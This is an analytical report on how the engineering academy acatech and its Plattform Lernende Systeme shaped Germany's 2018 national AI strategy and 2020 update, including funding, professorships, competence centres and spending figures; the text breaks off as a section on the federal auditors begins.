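# acatech's influence on Germany's national AI strategy of 2018 and its 2020 update

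## acatech, its AI platform and the two strategy documents

acatech, the German Academy of Science and Engineering, is a publicly funded academy with its seat in Munich. It advises politicians and the public on questions of technology. In November 2018 Germany's federal government adopted a national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), which it revised in December 2020, and in the two documents it set itself targets for research money, research centres and university professorships. acatech was close to the subject before the drafting began. In 2017, partly at acatech's suggestion, the federal research ministry had founded a national network of AI experts, the Plattform Lernende Systeme ("platform for learning systems"), with its office at the academy. How much acatech shaped the strategy is hard to judge without knowing who pays it, who sits in it and what the government promised.

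### The academy

acatech began in 2002 as a council for the engineering sciences. In law it is a registered non-profit association, as acatech's *Transparency* page sets out, and not an agency of any ministry. Its standing changed in 2008, when the federation and the sixteen states (the Länder) took it into the research funding that they provide jointly. Their science ministers meet in the Joint Science Conference, or GWK. According to GWK's *1,5 Millionen Euro für die Deutsche Akademie der Technikwissenschaften* (2008), the ministers justified the step by the academy's importance beyond any single state and by the interest of the country as a whole in its work. They also wanted a voice in its decisions, and in June 2008 acatech's Senate elected the two GWK chairs as members.

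acatech now describes its task as an advisory mandate from the federation and from Bavaria, its home state. The mandate is for advice only, and no ministry has to follow it.

The academy had 259 members from science and business in 2008. The scientific members work unpaid, and the Senate includes senior people from companies, trade unions, non-governmental bodies and the large research organisations. The presidents of the period also came from both science and business. Henning Kagermann, a physicist and former chief executive of the software company SAP, stepped down in May 2018 after almost nine years as co-president. Karl-Heinz Streibich, who had run another German software company, Software AG, then led the academy with Dieter Spath, an engineer who had headed a Fraunhofer institute for applied research on work and production.

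Chancellor Angela Merkel spoke at the handover. According to acatech's annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2018*, she praised Kagermann as a voice one could no longer imagine being without, and again asked acatech to prepare the "innovation dialogue" between government, business and science. The account is acatech's own, but the commission is a matter of record, and it means that the academy had regular access to the chancellor in the year of the AI strategy. Such access is necessary for influence but is only weak evidence that acatech had any.

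acatech's public funding is modest. For 2009 the federal government and the states granted it €1.5 million in core funding, in equal shares. That covered about a third of its budget, and the academy planned to raise the rest from business donations and research grants. By 2018 the yearly core funding had reached €2.5 million, and that year the GWK raised it to €3.75 million. Bavaria paid the whole increase of €1.25 million. Since then the federal government, the sixteen states together, and Bavaria separately have each paid a third. If the federal government was still paying half of the old sum, its contribution did not change, so the increase is no sign that it was rewarding the academy for its part in AI policy.

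In 2024 the planned figure still rounded to €3.8 million, against €13.9 million for the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, according to *Gemeinsame Forschungsförderung durch Bund und Länder 2023 und 2024*, a table from the German centre for research on higher education (DZHW). acatech also receives money for individual projects from public sources, and from its Friends Association, a separate body that collects support for the academy. In September 2024 acatech moved its practical transfer projects into a legally independent foundation to separate them more clearly from scientific advice.

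### The platform

The research ministry founded the Plattform Lernende Systeme in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech and the Autonomous Systems Forum, a working group of the government's advisory council on technology policy. The ministry pays for the platform separately from acatech's core funding. "Learning systems" here means machines, robots and software that use data to carry out a task without a programmer specifying each step.

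About 200 experts from research, business and civil society belong to the platform and work unpaid in its seven groups. Plattform Lernende Systeme's flyer *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Wohl der Gesellschaft gestalten* (2018) lists these groups. Four deal with general questions: the underlying technology and data science; work, training and the interaction of people with machines; security, privacy, law and ethics; and new business models. The other three cover fields of use: transport; health and care; and "hostile environments" such as the deep sea, space or contaminated sites. The groups write application scenarios, guidelines and recommendations. The platform keeps an online map of AI projects and research institutions in Germany.

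The federal research minister and a president of acatech jointly chair the steering committee, which decides the platform's direction. In May 2018 the chairs were Anja Karliczek and Dieter Spath, and by 2020 Streibich had replaced Spath. The committee's members in 2020 included Tanja Rückert, a division head at the engineering company Bosch, and Wolfgang Wahlster of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), to which the government gave a special role in its strategy. acatech staff in Munich and Berlin coordinate the platform's work.

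One of the platform's stated aims is to act as an "independent broker" between different points of view, which is in tension with Karliczek's role in chairing it. Karliczek's ministry was one of the three that wrote the strategy, and in the foreword to Plattform Lernende Systeme's 2020 progress report, *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Nutzen der Gesellschaft gestalten*, the minister announced that the government would now update the strategy. Because the minister helped to steer the platform that advised the ministry, it is difficult to tell which of the two bodies first had the ideas they share.

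### The strategy of November 2018

Three ministries wrote the strategy together: education and research, economic affairs and energy, and labour and social affairs. The official English text, the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), has three goals of equal rank. The first is to make Germany and Europe "a leading centre for AI" and so protect the country's competitiveness. The second is responsible use of AI that serves the good of society. The third is to integrate AI into society ethically, legally and culturally through public dialogue and active policy. Twelve fields of action follow, from research and start-ups to data, regulation and technical standards.

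The government also had to say what it meant by AI. It distinguished "strong" AI, with intellectual abilities equal to or beyond those of humans, from "weak" AI, which solves specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science, and it oriented the strategy to the weak kind. Five areas fell under the definition:

- automated deduction and machine proofs
- knowledge-based systems, which model human expertise
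- pattern recognition, including machine learning
- robotics
- interaction between people and machines through language, images and gestures

This definition is broad enough that a chair in robotics or formal logic can count as an AI chair just as well as one in machine learning, which matters when counting the new professorships. The platform took the same view of the technology and, in its 2020 progress report, classed every AI system then technically feasible as weak AI.

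In the strategy, the government wrote that "up to and including 2025, the Federation intends to provide around €3 billion". The 2019 budget included a first €500 million for that year "and the following years". The rest was to come from part of an increase in research spending that the government had already earmarked for raising research and development to 3.5% of national output. Some of the strategy's measures were also already under way, with their costs included in the existing financial plan. The €3 billion therefore overlapped with research spending that the government had already planned. The government expected contributions from business, science and the states to at least double the total.

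In the strategy, the government promised to develop the existing research centres, add others and form "a national network of at least twelve centres and application hubs". The twelve include the hubs, which are meant to carry results into industry, so this was not a promise of twelve research centres. The government argued against a single national centre because German expertise and the firms that might use it are spread across the country.

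The third target is "We want to create at least 100 additional professorships for AI", whereas the government had written "we will" for the centres. It did not say when the posts should start, how long they should last or who would pay for them once federal support ran out. It promised to explore an "AI professorship programme" with the states.

In the strategy, the government said it would develop the platform into an "Artificial Intelligence Platform" for dialogue with civil society. The platform would also serve as an advisory body on research cooperation. The government noted that many comments from science and business had asked for such an expansion, and added that the platform's structures should become more representative.

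### The update of December 2020

Two years later, the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2020) published its update, the *Fortschreibung 2020*. It grouped the twelve fields of action under five headings: people, research, transfer and application, the regulatory framework, and society. It also placed new emphasis on the Covid-19 pandemic, the environment and European cooperation.

The largest change was in the money. In June 2020 the governing coalition had agreed on an economic recovery package, and with it an extra €2 billion for AI, which brought the planned total to €5 billion by 2025. When the update appeared, the government was still working out how to divide the extra sum. (The OECD, the Paris-based economic organisation, places the announcement after the update in its later review of German AI policy. The government's own list of dates puts it six months before.)

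The government kept its target of twelve centres. Six already existed: DFKI and five university centres, in Berlin, Dresden/Leipzig, Dortmund/Sankt Augustin, Munich and Tübingen. The government expected to reach twelve by adding further application hubs. The five university centres were to receive permanent funding if a scientific evaluation went well.

The government also reaffirmed the 100 professorships, in slightly weaker words. In 2018 it had wanted to create at least 100 itself, but now it aimed to *support the establishment* of 100 new AI professorships at German universities. The routes it named included posts at the competence centres and a new Humboldt professorship for AI, an award meant to bring leading researchers to German universities from abroad. It also named two existing programmes that the federal government runs with the states and that are not specific to AI: the tenure-track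 programme for junior professors and the excellence strategy for top university research.

The platform has a smaller role in this text. The government planned to work with it on examples of good practice for companies, and cited its working groups and its map as one way to observe how AI spreads in Germany.

### Why the federation cannot simply create professorships

Germany's states finance its universities, pass the laws that govern them and set the pay scales for their professors, most of whom are civil servants of the state in which they teach. A federal cabinet that announces a hundred new professorships therefore cannot create them itself.

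Article 91b of the Basic Law, the German constitution, allows the federation and the states to agree to jointly fund science, research and teaching where the matter has more than regional importance. An agreement that mainly concerns universities needs the consent of all sixteen states. acatech's core funding is also based on this article.

The tenure-track programme shows how such an agreement works. In 2016 the federation and the states agreed to fund 1,000 junior professorships in any subject. The federation pays a flat rate, €121.5 million in the 2024 budget, while the university's state has to secure the financing as a whole, according to the notes to the DZHW table. The university chooses the subject and the person, so no federal ministry decides whether any of these posts goes to AI, although the government listed the programme among its routes to the 100 AI professorships.

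The federation and the states agreed on a different arrangement for the competence centres. According to a press release on the science news service idw, the centres receive permanent funding from 2022, half from the federation and half from the host state. The federation contributes at most €50 million a year across all five university centres, and funds a centre only if its state matches the amount.

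Pay is a harder obstacle. The government wrote in 2018 that companies can often offer AI researchers much better terms than public institutions can. In 2020 it could promise only to raise the matter with the states and to canvass ("werben") for better salaries for AI professors. The target of 100 was in effect an offer of federal money and a request to the sixteen state governments, so its success depended on how many states and universities accepted.

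### Chronology

- **20 March 2017:** The Autonomous Systems Forum presents its recommendations. The research ministry founds the Plattform Lernende Systeme in the same year.
- **29 May 2018:** Chancellor Merkel holds a hearing with AI experts.
- **18 July 2018:** The cabinet adopts the key points paper, its outline for the strategy. The Bundesregierung (2018) cites both the forum's recommendations and the hearing as groundwork.
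- **15 November 2018:** The cabinet adopts the AI strategy.
- **15 November 2019:** The government publishes an interim report, in which the Bundesregierung (2019) counts 30 AI professorships advertised worldwide.
- **June 2020:** The coalition raises the planned spending from €3 billion to €5 billion.
- **December 2020:** The government publishes the update.
- **2022:** Permanent joint funding of the five university competence centres begins.
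- **2023–2024:** The three ministries review how far they have carried out the strategy, and commission the OECD to compare Germany's position in AI with that of other countries.
- **2025:** The strategy's spending period ends. In July a new federal government adopts the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, a wider technology programme with AI as one of its key technologies.

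## How advice reached the 2018 strategy and the 2020 update

Whether acatech influenced the strategy depends on what counts as influence. The weakest test is whether people from acatech or the platform sat in the meetings or sent in comments. A harder test is whether an adviser's recommendation turns up later in the government's document, ideally in wording too specific for coincidence. The hardest is whether the outcome would have differed without the adviser. This can only be judged indirectly, from what the government had decided before the advice arrived and who else was asking for the same thing.

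### The Autonomous Systems Forum

The advice that led to the 2018 strategy began with the Hightech-Forum, a council of 20 people that had advised the government on innovation policy since early 2015. It set up eight working groups, including the Autonomous Systems Forum. That group's final report of March 2017, *Fachforum Autonome Systeme*, covers machines and software that can reach a given goal without human control or detailed programming. The group concentrated on factories, road and rail transport, homes, and places too dangerous for people.

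acatech's part in this was large. Henning Kagermann, then its president, was the forum's spokesman and stands first among the report's authors. Two acatech employees head the list of those who coordinated and edited the text, and acatech had co-published the interim report in 2016. But six officials also took part, three each from the research ministry and the economics ministry. Both ministries later helped to write the AI strategy, so some of the advice that they received in 2017 may have been their own.

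Kagermann handed the report to Chancellor Merkel and Johanna Wanka, then research minister, at the CeBIT computer fair. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Autonomous Systems*, Wanka announced a "forward-looking project" on the subject. This met the experts' request that the government add autonomous systems to its list of "future projects" and pursue eight recommendations there. Their German recommendations do not mention a platform by name, so the idea of a standing network with an office at acatech probably took shape after the report or alongside it.

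### What survived into the key points paper

By early 2018 the new governing coalition had decided to have some kind of AI strategy. According to a Deutscher Bundestag paper, its coalition agreement included a national "master plan" for AI and a national research consortium to be built out of the platform. The United States, China and the European Union had published their own strategies. Germany would therefore have produced a strategy with or without acatech, but how far acatech affected its contents remains unclear.

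The cabinet adopted its key points paper on 18 July 2018. In it the Bundesregierung wrote that the key points built "among other things" on the forum's recommendations, on the Chancellor's hearing with experts in May and on preparatory work by the ministries. This is the best official evidence for acatech's influence, since the government put a report that acatech's president had led at the head of its sources. (The English version, the German Federal Government's *Key points for a Federal Government Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lacks the words "among other things", which makes the list look complete.)

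Several of the forum's recommendations have counterparts in both later documents:

| Subject | Forum, March 2017 | Key points paper, July 2018 | Strategy, November 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public debate | An early and long-term dialogue on opportunities, limits and risks | Dialogues with civil society, with the platform as organiser | Dialogue with civil society, with the platform as host |
| Traceable decisions | Research on how to trace a system's decisions | Methods to control and retrace algorithmic forecasts and decisions | Research on explainable and accountable forecasting and decision systems |
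| Data for machine learning | Anonymised data from public bodies and companies | More open public data; "data partnerships" between companies | Incentives for voluntary data sharing; a cloud platform |
| Work and training | Studies of the effects on jobs; roadmaps for new qualifications | A national further-training strategy | The same strategy, plus monitoring of skills |

Most of these matches are too general to be strong evidence of influence, because almost any group of experts writing about AI in 2017 would have called for public dialogue, better data and more training. On traceable decisions, the key points paper and the strategy both use a distinctive phrase, algorithmic "forecasting and decision-making systems". The forum's recommendations do not contain it, so the ministries' drafters must have taken it from somewhere else or coined it themselves.

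A closer match with the forum's advice appears outside the two documents. The forum had asked for a roadmap for technical standards. The government left this out of the key points paper, where it considered only a stronger European voice in standards bodies. But in November 2018 it told parliament that the economics ministry was supporting such a roadmap at DIN, the German standards institute. The project was to cover ethics and standards for AI in autonomous machines and vehicles, the forum's own subject, rather than AI in general. DIN may have had the idea independently.

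Other recommendations dropped out at this stage. The forum wanted a common simulation environment for certifying autonomous systems, with people, law and ethics as part of the test. The key points paper includes test fields and real-world laboratories, but no simulation environment. The forum also wanted the government to settle whether the manufacturer, the operator or the user is liable when an autonomous system causes damage. The word "liability" does not occur in the key points paper. The nearest passage is a promise to clarify the "legal relationship between those involved", which could include liability but commits the government to very little.

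The strategy's best-known targets, €3 billion, twelve centres and hubs and 100 professorships, all entered the text between July and November 2018. They do not come from the forum's eight recommendations, which give no sum of money or number of research centres and do not mention professorships. In the key points paper, the government promised further competence centres and new AI chairs but gave no figures.

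### The consultation and the six specialist forums

The government consulted during that interval. On the day the cabinet adopted the key points, de.digital (2018), a government website, announced a consultation of national associations, organisations and institutions, together with expert workshops and specialist forums. The office of Plattform Lernende Systeme announced in *Platform supports German Federal Government’s AI strategy* that the platform's members would take part.

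Accounts of Plattform Lernende Systeme's influence on the strategy differ. When the government finalised the strategy, the platform's office issued a press release, *The German federal government’s AI strategy*, claiming "a major contribution to the AI strategy's development". It based this claim on the 19 platform members who had sat in the six specialist forums, where about 140 experts advised the government.

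Ten days earlier the government had answered a question on the same point from Left Party members of parliament, who had asked what role the platform was to have in drafting, carrying out and evaluating the strategy. The one-sentence answer, published in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erarbeitung einer KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (2018), was that platform members had taken part in the online consultation and, as experts, in the specialist forums.

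The two accounts agree on the facts, but only the platform's office concluded that the contribution was major. The research ministry sent the government's answer, and as the platform's founder it had no obvious reason to play down the platform's role. But ministries tend to answer such questions as briefly as they can, and several other replies in the same document merely refer to earlier ones. The answer is therefore poor evidence that the platform had no influence, though it does not support the claim of a major one.

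The press release cites no proposal from the 19 platform members that the government accepted. These members made up about one in seven of the experts, and all of them had other posts. A professor or a company's head of research might have been invited because of that post rather than their membership in the platform.

The forums also met late in the process. The key points paper already listed the strategy's twelve fields of action in almost the same order, and only innovation competitions and transfer to business later changed places. The German Federal Government reported that comments in the consultation were "broadly in line" with its goals. On research, where the specialist forum met in Berlin on 13 September 2018, it found that the vast majority approved of its decentralised approach. Experts who approve of an outline take part in the process without changing the result. The experts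 consulted may have had more effect on details, since the strategy is much more specific than the outline and includes, for example, a target of 50 flagship applications of AI for the environment and the climate.

### The platform's own place in the strategy

The influence of acatech is most plausible in the passages about the platform itself. The platform might not have existed without acatech's suggestion in 2017, and the government would then have had to find another host for its public dialogue. The plan to enlarge the platform dates from the key points paper, in which the government also wanted to use it to develop application scenarios that would help clarify technical, ethical and legal questions.

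The platform maintains an online map that the research and economics ministries launched in December 2018, according to the German government.

But the strategy gave the platform a smaller role in research than the coalition agreement had. The coalition had wanted to build the national research consortium out of the platform. In the strategy, the consortium became a network of competence centres, university research groups, data and computing facilities and transfer hubs. The platform was to advise on research cooperation rather than form the core of the consortium, so acatech did not get a central position in AI research.

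### Other advisers

The government's list of sources includes both the Chancellor's hearing of 29 May 2018 and the Autonomous Systems Forum. The key points paper does not name the experts at the hearing or describe their advice. Because acatech already had regular access to Merkel through the innovation dialogue, the hearing could equally have been a second channel for its views or a source of competing advice.

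In the answer of November 2018, the government confirmed to parliament that Roland Berger, a management consultancy, was the only private contractor that worked on the strategy. It referred to an earlier answer for the firm's tasks and fee. A contractor that helps to organise or draft a strategy is more closely involved in producing it than an expert who attends one forum, but a contract alone does not show that the firm contributed ideas.

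The most striking match in the whole process is with proposals by the economist Dietmar Harhoff and three co-authors, which the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung published in May 2018, two months before the key points paper. In *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz*, Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018) argued that because nobody can predict how AI research will develop over the next five to ten years, a strategy should concentrate on building a dynamic and broad "AI ecosystem" of researchers, companies, investors and start-ups, rather than on single research approaches or applications.

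The government made the same argument in the strategy's chapter on research. It said that reliable predictions about the next few years were impossible, so its research strategy would focus on "building a broad-based, dynamic ecosystem" rather than on "individual approaches or applications". The two arguments match in premise, conclusion and wording, and none of the Autonomous Systems Forum's recommendations comes as close to the final text.

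The key points paper contains a second, smaller parallel. Harhoff and colleagues wanted universities to teach AI skills "not only in computer science" but also in other science and engineering degrees. The government used almost the same sentence and added the social sciences.

Yet the government did not list this paper among its sources, while it did list the forum, whose work is less recognisable in the strategy. The source list is evidently an unreliable guide to where the text came from. The match between the paper and the strategy does not prove the paper's influence either, because the think tank and the ministries may both have drawn on ideas already circulating in Berlin that spring. The government also did not adopt everything in the paper. Harhoff and colleagues had asked for milestones with measurable indicators, and two years later opposition members of parliament were still complaining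 that the strategy had none.

Companies lobbied as well. KI Bundesverband, the association of German AI companies, complained in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, dated 25 June 2018, that most funding in Europe went to projects close to the market and not to "moonshots". Three weeks later, in its key points paper, the government wanted more support for breakthrough innovation, with AI as a possible first subject. Officials had probably thought of this already, since three weeks is very little time for a new demand to pass through three ministries.

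The ministries themselves were probably the most important source. Before drafting, officials studied the AI strategies of other countries. The forum had asked for little more on employment than studies and qualification roadmaps. The key points paper, however, has a long chapter on work, with trial spaces in companies and a review of works councils' rights when employers introduce AI. These are typical concerns of a labour ministry, and the labour ministry was one of the three that led the drafting, though it had not taken part in the forum.

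### The update of 2020

There is less evidence that advice reached the update. The platform published its progress report in the last months of 2020, judging by a picture from an event that September and a foreword in which Karliczek, the research minister, treats the update as still to come. The report surveys the working groups' results, with interviews and examples from companies. It does not list demands for the new strategy, so it is weak evidence of advice to the drafters.

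The platform's report contains a close match with the update. Karliczek wrote in the foreword that the government wanted to respond to current developments and focus its measures. The Bundesregierung (2020) opened its summary of the update by saying that it was focusing its measures in view of current developments in AI. The sentence in the foreword is the minister's own, so the wording passed from the ministry to the platform, even though the platform's report preceded the update.

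In the update, the government gave the platform tasks, such as collecting good practice for companies. These tasks show that the government found the platform useful for carrying out policy, but not that the platform helped make it.

The government was more forthcoming about two other bodies, the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI and the Data Ethics Commission, which the government had appointed in 2018 to propose ethical standards for data policy, algorithms and AI. Before the inquiry commission had delivered its final report, the liberal FDP asked how the update would reflect the findings of both. The government replied in November 2020 that it had followed their work attentively and taken their results into account, according to the Bundestag's *Zwei Jahre KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung*.

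The FDP had asked about these two commissions by name, so the absence of acatech and the platform from the reply is no evidence that they had no part in the update. The government also did not name any proposal that it had accepted from either commission. The Data Ethics Commission's final report had been due in autumn 2019, which left about a year to work through it. The inquiry commission's final report was not due until the end of October 2020, about two weeks before the government's reply. Any real effect the inquiry commission had on the update must therefore have come mostly from its earlier work, which the government could follow while it was going on.

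The idea of an ecosystem had become more prominent by the 2020 update. In the update's English summary, the German Federal Government (2020) made "establishing and expanding AI ecosystems" in Germany and Europe a central task. The term was so common by then that its use was no longer evidence of one think tank's influence.

Advisers could still hope to influence how the ministries spent the update's extra €2 billion, but the amount came from a political bargain during the pandemic.

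### How independent was the advice?

One objection to acatech's role is that the academy is close to industry, and the makeup and advice of its Autonomous Systems Forum support this objection. Three of the forum's six working groups had leaders from companies: Siemens, the railway operator Deutsche Bahn and the electrical firm Hager. Of the more than 70 other experts, about 30 worked for companies, five of them for SAP, which Kagermann had once run. One came from the trade union confederation and two from the federation of consumer organisations. The forum also recommended that the government work closely with the industries concerned when designing regulation.

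Fanta and Kurz (2018) found a similar leaning in the key points paper. In *Eckpunkte für neue KI-Strategie*, they objected that the government was praising the benefits of AI above all for German business and wanted to open public data to commercial use. They were criticizing the government, not acatech, but the forum also recommended releasing data from public authorities.

acatech and the platform answer this kind of objection in their accounts of themselves. They point to unpaid members, to the presence of trade unions and civil society alongside companies, and to the platform's aim of being an "independent broker". There is something in this. The forum's group on law and society had a leader from Stiftung Warentest, a consumer testing foundation, and the experts wrote that society "can and must" set limits where autonomous systems bring more risks than opportunities. Still, three representatives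 of workers and consumers among more than 70 experts is a thin counterweight.

The other objection is that the research ministry took advice from a platform it had founded and was funding. According to idw, the ministry also appointed every member of the platform's steering committee, which its own minister co-chaired. Unpaid membership is a good answer to the suspicion that experts say what they are paid to say, but it doesn't solve the problem of selection, because a ministry that appoints its advisers has some control over which disagreements it will hear.

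The decision to enlarge the platform shows the difficulty. The government justified it by citing the many comments in favour, but it had already announced the plan in the July key points paper, before the consultation began.

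## The research money and the competence centres

The ministries wrote a figure of €3 billion into the strategy in autumn 2018 and only later worked out how to spend it. The Greens, then in opposition, asked how the sum would be split across the years up to 2025 and between new and existing measures. The Bundesregierung (2019) replied in February that it could not say until the cabinet had settled the main budget figures for 2020 to 2023.

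The 2019 budget included a first instalment of €500 million, but ministries could pay out only €50 million of it that year. The other €450 million consisted of commitment authorisations, which allow a ministry to sign contracts now and pay for them in later years. In February 2019 all of this money was still blocked because the ministries had not yet agreed on a joint plan for it. The three ministries in charge of the strategy also had about €92 million for existing AI programmes in their own 2019 budgets, two thirds of it at the research ministry. This was nearly twice the new cash available that year.

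This explains part of the disappointment that followed. On 15 November 2019, the day the government published its interim report, the digital industry association Bitkom (2019) called the implementation "disappointing" and complained that the "modest" €500 million a year had had almost no effect so far. Citing a US debate over a 100-billion-dollar programme, it asked the government to check whether the strategy was big enough. Bitkom's members would gain from larger subsidies, and a programme still under debate is a poor comparison for money already in a budget. Bitkom was probably right that little had happened yet, but more money each year would not have helped much while ministries could spend only a tenth of what they had.

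Bitkom also wanted the government to concentrate on two fields, autonomous mobility and personalised medicine. The government had already rejected that approach in its February answer, saying that AI was developing too fast and that setting priorities would only narrow its options. On funding, it argued that a fair comparison with other countries would have to include spending by the German states and companies, and that most American federal money for AI was in the defence budget.

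### How much of the €5 billion was new

In March 2024 the Christian Democrats, by then in opposition, asked how much the ministries had spent of the €5 billion planned since the stimulus package of June 2020. The Bundesregierung (2024) answered that it had so far provided €3.5 billion in additional funds, made up of €500 million in each of the budgets for 2019, 2020 and 2021 and €2 billion from the stimulus package.

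The government did not explain what had become of the other €1.5 billion. Most likely, the original €3 billion had always included research spending that the government was planning anyway, as the strategy indicated. Alternatively, the new coalition, which took office in December 2021, may have stopped adding instalments. Either way, only half of the original €3 billion had appeared as additional money by March 2024, which was less new money for AI than the stimulus package contributed.

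The ministries had paid out about €1.97 billion of the €3.5 billion and committed a further €1.04 billion. That left a little under €500 million uncommitted 21 months before the end of the spending period.

KI Bundesverband (2023) complained in August 2023 that the government had spent only €1.28 billion by May of that year. The association gave no source, and it had a reason to stress unspent money because it was campaigning for a large computing centre for German AI companies. (The government later rejected the proposal as unsuitable and said it had no money for it.) But the association's figure is compatible with the official one. If both cover the same funds, the ministries spent about €690 million in the following ten months, a considerably faster rate than before.

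Some delay is normal in research funding, because recipients draw on a grant over several years. By November 2020, for example, the economics ministry's AI innovation competition was funding 20 large consortia with projects of more than €10 million each, according to the Deutscher Bundestag, but the ministry had paid out only €16.5 million in total.

### Planned and actual spending

A second set of official figures covers all federal spending on AI, whether or not it came from the strategy's additional funds. In February 2024 the Bundesregierung put this at €1.54 billion for 2022 and 2023. The Bundesregierung's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Hochschulbildung* (2024) gives the research ministry's own AI budget as over €1.6 billion for the 2021 to 2025 parliament. The two totals are similar only because the ministry's figure covers a longer period.

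| Year | Additional money for the strategy | All federal AI spending | Research ministry's AI money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €500m, of which €50m payable that year | no total given | €61.5m in existing budget lines |
| 2020 | €500m, plus €2bn from the stimulus package | no total given | no total given |
| 2021 | €500m | no total given | no total given |
| 2022 | none listed | €1.54bn for 2022 and 2023 together | about €280m made available |
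| 2023 | none listed | see 2022 | over €405m made available |
| 2024 | none listed by March | €836m committed by February | about the level of 2023 planned |
| 2025 | not yet decided in March 2024 | not yet decided in February 2024 | part of the €1.6bn for the whole parliament |

The columns overlap, so adding them up would count some of the money twice. They also measure different things, since universities and companies have not necessarily received the money that a ministry has made available or committed.

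In 2022 and 2023 the research ministry accounted for about €685 million, less than half of the government's total of €1.54 billion. If the ministry kept to its budget, it had a little over €900 million left for 2024 and 2025. The government could assign about three quarters of the €1.54 billion to a purpose: €730 million to research, €209 million to start-ups and smaller companies, €182 million to infrastructure and €28 million to professorships. It could not clearly assign the remaining €391 million. For 2024 the unassigned share was larger, at 43% of the €836 million.

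KI Bundesverband warned that the draft budget for 2024 contained clear cuts to AI funding across the ministries. By February 2024 there was little sign of these cuts. The government put AI's share of the federal budget at about 0.19% in 2023 and 0.18% in 2024, counting only money it had already committed.

Both planned and actual figures are available for one programme, a joint initiative of the federal government and the states on AI in higher education, which pays for new courses and for AI systems at universities. The two had set aside €33 million a year for it. The federal government reported payments of €37.3 million in 2022, including some delayed from the year before, and €24.2 million in 2023. By mid-August 2024 it had paid out €10.7 million for that year and expected considerably more by December. Over its first two full years, the initiative spent about 93% of the planned amount,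 a much higher share than the strategy's additional funds as a whole.

acatech's network appears only once in these answers about money. The far-right AfD asked which outside bodies had advised the government, before the 2024 budget, on which AI projects to fund and with how much. The Bundesregierung replied that it regularly exchanged views with experts, "for example" through the Plattform Lernende Systeme, and added that parliament decides on the budget. The platform was the only organisation it named. This confirms that the ministries were still listening to the platform five years after the strategy, but the government did not link any project or sum to its advice.

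### The dispute over indicators

Even complete spending figures would not show whether the strategy worked. The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the federal government, called for measurable indicators directly after the strategy appeared. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, members of the FDP mentioned this call when they questioned the government in autumn 2020. They also cited the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, which in 2019 had proposed its own indicators and used them to monitor German AI policy with appliedAI, an initiative of the Munich start-up centre UnternehmerTUM.

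The government answered in November 2020 that it was compiling indicators and would keep developing them, but it did not name any. Each ministry was monitoring its own spending under the ordinary budget rules. The FDP also asked whether there would be clear benchmarks for the extra €2 billion, and the government said it had not yet decided how to design those measures.

The government had no figures of its own on the number of AI start-ups, AI researchers or patents in each branch of AI, and said there was no generally accepted definition of any of these. The strategy's broad definition of AI made counting them even harder. The government also said it usually could not assign its funding to a single technology, because many projects combine several. Its later totals for AI spending therefore depend on how each ministry chose to classify its projects.

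The government also lacked a way to measure the effect of its "AI trainers", advisers who visit smaller companies. In early 2019 it set them a target of at least 1,000 contacts with companies a year, and by November 2020 they had made more than 3,400. The target counted only contacts, so the trainers could meet it even if no company adopted AI. Asked whether the visits had achieved anything, the government could say only that more than half of the companies advised by its digital centres went on to digitise something. It could not separate the trainers' work from the centres' other advice.

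In 2021 the next coalition promised to strengthen investment in AI "measurably". When the AfD asked what the word meant, the federal government replied in February 2024 that both more money and better results from it could help to make Germany a leading location for AI. It gave no target for either. As evidence of Germany's strength, it said the country was among the top five for AI research, measured for example by publications. That may well be true, but Germany was already strong in research before 2018, and the effect of the strategy cannot be separated from that of older programmes using a ranking.

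The government told parliament in March 2024 that the outside assessment it had commissioned, the OECD's 2024 review, would also contain recommendations. An international comparison helps in deciding what to do next, but it is a weaker test of the strategy, because a country's position in AI also depends on its companies, its states and what its competitors do. The initiative for AI in higher education was to have its own independent evaluation, with results expected in the second half of 2025. That is closer to what EFI had asked for, though it covers only a small part of the money.

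### From projects to permanent centres

Funding for the competence centres is easier to trace than funding for any other part of the strategy. The strategy did not create most of the centres. Four of the university centres already had federal approval when the cabinet adopted the strategy, and the one in Tübingen grew out of a research ministry programme for machine learning from 2018. In February 2019 the government listed the centres among the measures already under way.

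The strategy changed the size and permanence of the competence centres. In 2019 the centres drew up plans for expanding their research, structures and staff. That June an international scientific board judged the plans favourably and gave each centre its own recommendations. According to the Bundesregierung's *Zwischenbilanz bei der Berufung von 100 zusätzlichen KI-Professuren*, the government then decided to double the centres' project funding by 2022 and, together with the host states, to make their financing permanent. The research ministry budgeted about €23.7 million for them for 2020.

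The change came in July 2022, when the five university centres moved from project funding, which a ministry grants for a fixed term, to institutional funding, which continues from year to year. They are:

- the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD)
- the Lamarr Institute for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, in Dortmund and Sankt Augustin
- the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML)
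- the Tübingen AI Center
- the Center for Scalable Data Analytics and Artificial Intelligence (ScaDS), in Dresden and Leipzig

The research ministry now budgets €50 million a year for the five competence centres, about twice as much as in 2020. A centre that is sure to exist in ten years can offer researchers better prospects than one whose grant runs out in three, which matters when universities compete with companies for staff.

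The strategy's goal of at least twelve centres and application hubs is harder to check. In August 2024 the government still counted six centres, the five above and DFKI, as it had in 2020, so any growth had to come from the hubs. In February 2020 the research ministry invited applications for hubs in health care. Since 2022 it has also funded four AI service centres, which give researchers and companies access to computing power, but the government did not describe these as hubs. When the Christian Democrats asked in 2024 about networks linking universities, research institutes and companies, the government named the six centres but did not mention the hubs or the target. Its list was not meant to be complete, so the hubs may still exist. On this evidence, the government kept its promise to strengthen the existing centres, but it is doubtful whether it reached twelve centres and hubs.

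### What the auditors found

The Federal Court of Auditors (Bundesrechnungshof), which independently audits federal spending, examined the new arrangement and sent its findings to the research ministry on 25 November 2024. It summarised them for parliament's budget committee in *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 30* (2025). The news service Table.Briefings put this report online, although the court intended to publish it only after parliament had finished its deliberations.

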